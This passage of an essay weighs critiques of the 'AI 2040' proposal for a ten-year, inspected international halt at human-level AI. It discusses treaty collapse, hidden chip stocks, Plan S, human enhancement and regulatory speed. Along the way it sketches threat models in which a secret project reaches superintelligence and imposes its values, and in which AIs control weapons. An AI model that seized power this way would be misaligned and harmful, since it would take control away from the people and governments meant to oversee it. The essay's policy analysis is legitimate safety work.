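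Wei Dai, who argued for a long period of self-correction, raised a more worrying possibility in the same discussion. Once AI is competent enough, some religious believers will ask their assistants to keep them faithful, and others will do the same to prove their loyalty. The practice could spread without anyone planning to shape the far future. Another participant thought few groups would stay the same for more than a few hundred years, and suggested a rule that people must understand what they are giving up before they bind themselves forever. Past religions did change, but their members had no AI to keep their beliefs fixed. Ten extra years wouldn't remove this danger, and if such assistants became available during the halt, the practice might be widespread before the rule existed.

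### Why the authors don't want to wait longer

If the loss from delay is as small as Ord and Bostrom calculate, ten years seems a strangely short time to prepare for a future of millions or billions of years. Ord and Bostrom mostly agree that more preparation would be useful, but they doubt that people could keep waiting.

Their main worry is that the agreement would decay. Alexander's examples are the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Plan A puts the chance that its agreement collapses or weakens badly before 2040 at about 50%. If the annual risk stayed the same, an agreement would have about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years and a 3% chance of lasting 50. Inspections might make it more stable as they improved, but this is why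 a plan that needs centuries of continuous cooperation is so much harder than one that needs a decade.

Hidden computing power also becomes more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. The paper estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and assumes that China hides the other 1.5% of its own. It calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. A thirty-year halt might give the project enough time, and it could then impose its values on everyone, including those who had spent the halt in careful debate.

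Meanwhile, chips and training methods would improve, so inspections would have to become more intrusive, as Barnett warned. Alexander fears that people might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a university's computers. He thinks preventing this entirely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

Alexander adds a reason missing from the paper's main text. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates and failing politics might do more damage the longer people waited for AI's help. As researchers make AI safer, its remaining danger falls below that of everything else. He guesses that this reason alone would justify a slightly longer delay than the others allow, but still decades rather than centuries.

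### Plan S and a smarter population

The authors also describe "Plan S", an almost complete shutdown of AI research with no set end date. Commenters discussed a version meant to gain more than 25 years. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty is similar, because it would last until AI development could continue safely. Kokotajlo says Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. The authors' main objection is that the shutdown would probably break down and the race would restart.

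One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that governments could get around this by destroying the chip factories, the machines that make chips and the equipment that builds those machines. If the agreement collapsed, rebuilding them would take ten to twenty years, which would leave time for a new agreement. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about secret projects, because a hidden stock of 100,000 advanced chips could give its owner a large advantage in a world with few of them.

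The commenter expects the world to improve by itself during a long pause. In the next hundred years, it might make as much progress towards democracy and peace as Europe has made since 1926, until America and China were as friendly as France and Germany are now. But Europe's progress was not steady. A fifteen-year pause that began in 1926 would have ended in 1941, when Hitler controlled most of the continent. People can benefit from a good long-term trend only if they can choose when the pause ends, and they could lose that choice because the agreement is likely to collapse.

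Other people want a long pause so that humans can be made more intelligent first. When a commenter asked why Plan S left this out, Kokotajlo replied that he considered it less important than others do. The commenter answered that people would use the extra time for human enhancement, and compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. A population with IQs 45 points (three standard deviations) higher might see possibilities that nobody has thought of. Its average member would be more intelligent than all but about one in 740 people today.

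Kokotajlo thinks a change on this scale is almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely even within 60. Many people would find it abhorrent, and attitudes might change only after the first enhanced children had grown up. A pseudonymous researcher who wrote an article about editing adults' genes now says the article was much too optimistic, but still expects changes to embryos to work within the next couple of decades.

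If such changes became available in 2046, the first enhanced children would turn 20 in 2066. A 25-year shutdown that began in 2030 would end when they were nine. Human enhancement is therefore a reason to wait 40 years or more, but has little relevance to a ten-year delay.

Even then, enhancement might not make the future better. Kokotajlo points out that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent, and that enhanced people might race faster. The commenter thought most enhanced people would want to prevent a race. Intelligence alone didn't end slavery, which is a reason for caution. If rich parents got access first, enhancement could also create a new elite shortly before the most important decisions. More intelligent people would probably be better at working out which AI systems can suffer, but that ability wouldn't make them care about the suffering.

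### Whether superintelligence would arrive anyway

Some critics don't believe that people could hold AI at a human level for years. One commenter found it hard to take seriously a world where millions of human-level AIs exist and research is public, yet ten years later people still get to decide whether to hand over power. A co-author replied that if AI at the level of top experts was too hard to control, governments would have to halt progress at a lower level.

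The answer works if governments can tell in time which level is safe. It also reduces the benefits of the halt, because weaker AIs would help less with philosophy, forecasting and the other work planned for that period.

Another commenter expects researchers to find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Plan A lets them publish their discoveries, so anyone could use such a method. The commenter would ban the sharing of new research and, ideally, close the companies. Kokotajlo objects that this would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. That objection matters for the quality of the future, since a secret research programme would give the public little to deliberate about.

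A different criticism is that regulators might not slow progress enough. One commenter doubts that they could slow the improvement of training methods to less than half speed. The commenter imagined an American agency of 200 people, fifty of whom had joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the agency had looked into a suspicious new training method from India, companies in Europe and America had copied it. If superintelligence were one year away and the agreement only halved the overall pace, the world would gain one extra year instead of ten. Limits on chips would slow progress further, but most of the work planned for the 2030s depends on gaining nearly all ten years.

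### How much comes from time

In the scenario, America is wise and far-sighted "by narrative fiat", as Alexander puts it, while other countries behave as they normally would. The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that this leaves the hardest political problem unsolved. Inspectors can check whether both sides are keeping a deal, but the deal must first be attractive to both. China would want access to methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make.

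Governments would have to keep making good decisions after the agreement. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic complains that the scenario describes in detail how the two countries could destroy each other's data centres, but barely covers how they would settle disagreements before reaching that point. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at and threaten each other until they agree to ban a risky kind of AI. The critic sees no reason to expect wise decisions from a procedure that rewards bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that inspections and public research would be an improvement even if governments otherwise had to muddle through, and asked for better suggestions.

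Another critic in that discussion argued that any government able to carry out Plan A could carry out a version that kept more power for itself, for example by dropping the privacy rules and reading what people ask their AIs. Kokotajlo answered that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments sharing power would be far less bad than one dictator. He is right about that, but the critic's point shows that China and America could agree to the ten-year delay without agreeing to distribute power widely.

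The gains that the authors describe depend on time to very different degrees:

| Claimed gain | What extra years add | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| More companies and countries with the best AI | Time to catch up while the limit holds | Public research and open access |
| A dividend for everyone | Time to pass it and correct mistakes | A majority that keeps paying it |
| AI forecasters that people can trust | A record of forecasts that people can check | Training for accuracy, not persuasion |
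| Considered values for AIs | Years of debate with AI's help | Leaders who act on the results |
| Fair rules for space | Very little | Agreement between powerful states |

The rules for space depend least on time. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966, and countries began signing the finished treaty in January 1967. Legislators could also pass a dividend quickly if enough of them wanted it. Competitors catching up is the gain closest to automatic, because they would try to do it under almost any government. Developing trustworthy forecasters and considered values takes both years and good decisions.

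The comparison between Plan A and a future in which governments act less wisely and superintelligence comes sooner changes two things at once. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary governments without a delay achieve a future worth 0.10 of the best feasible one. Delay alone would raise this to 0.11, wise government alone to 0.12, and both together to 0.16. Of the total gain of 0.06, delay alone accounts for 0.01 and wise government alone for 0.02. The other 0.03 appears only when wise governments have the extra time to act.

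The real numbers could be quite different, but the scenario fits this pattern better than one in which the extra time itself produces most of the improvement. Under ordinary governments, a ten-year delay would probably bring more competition between AI companies and a longer record of which AI advisers to trust. Governments might also pay a dividend, since voters who had lost their jobs would demand one. There is much less reason to expect fair treatment of digital minds or an equal division of the galaxies.

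Krier prefers trial and error to a grand plan. The authors reply that Plan A gives people ten more years for trial and error, while a fast transition might give them a few months. This is their best argument for the extra time, because it doesn't require governments to get things right the first time. A government that set the dividend too low in 2033 could raise it in 2034. It would have far fewer chances to correct its mistakes once AIs controlled the missiles and ownership of the galaxies had been assigned.
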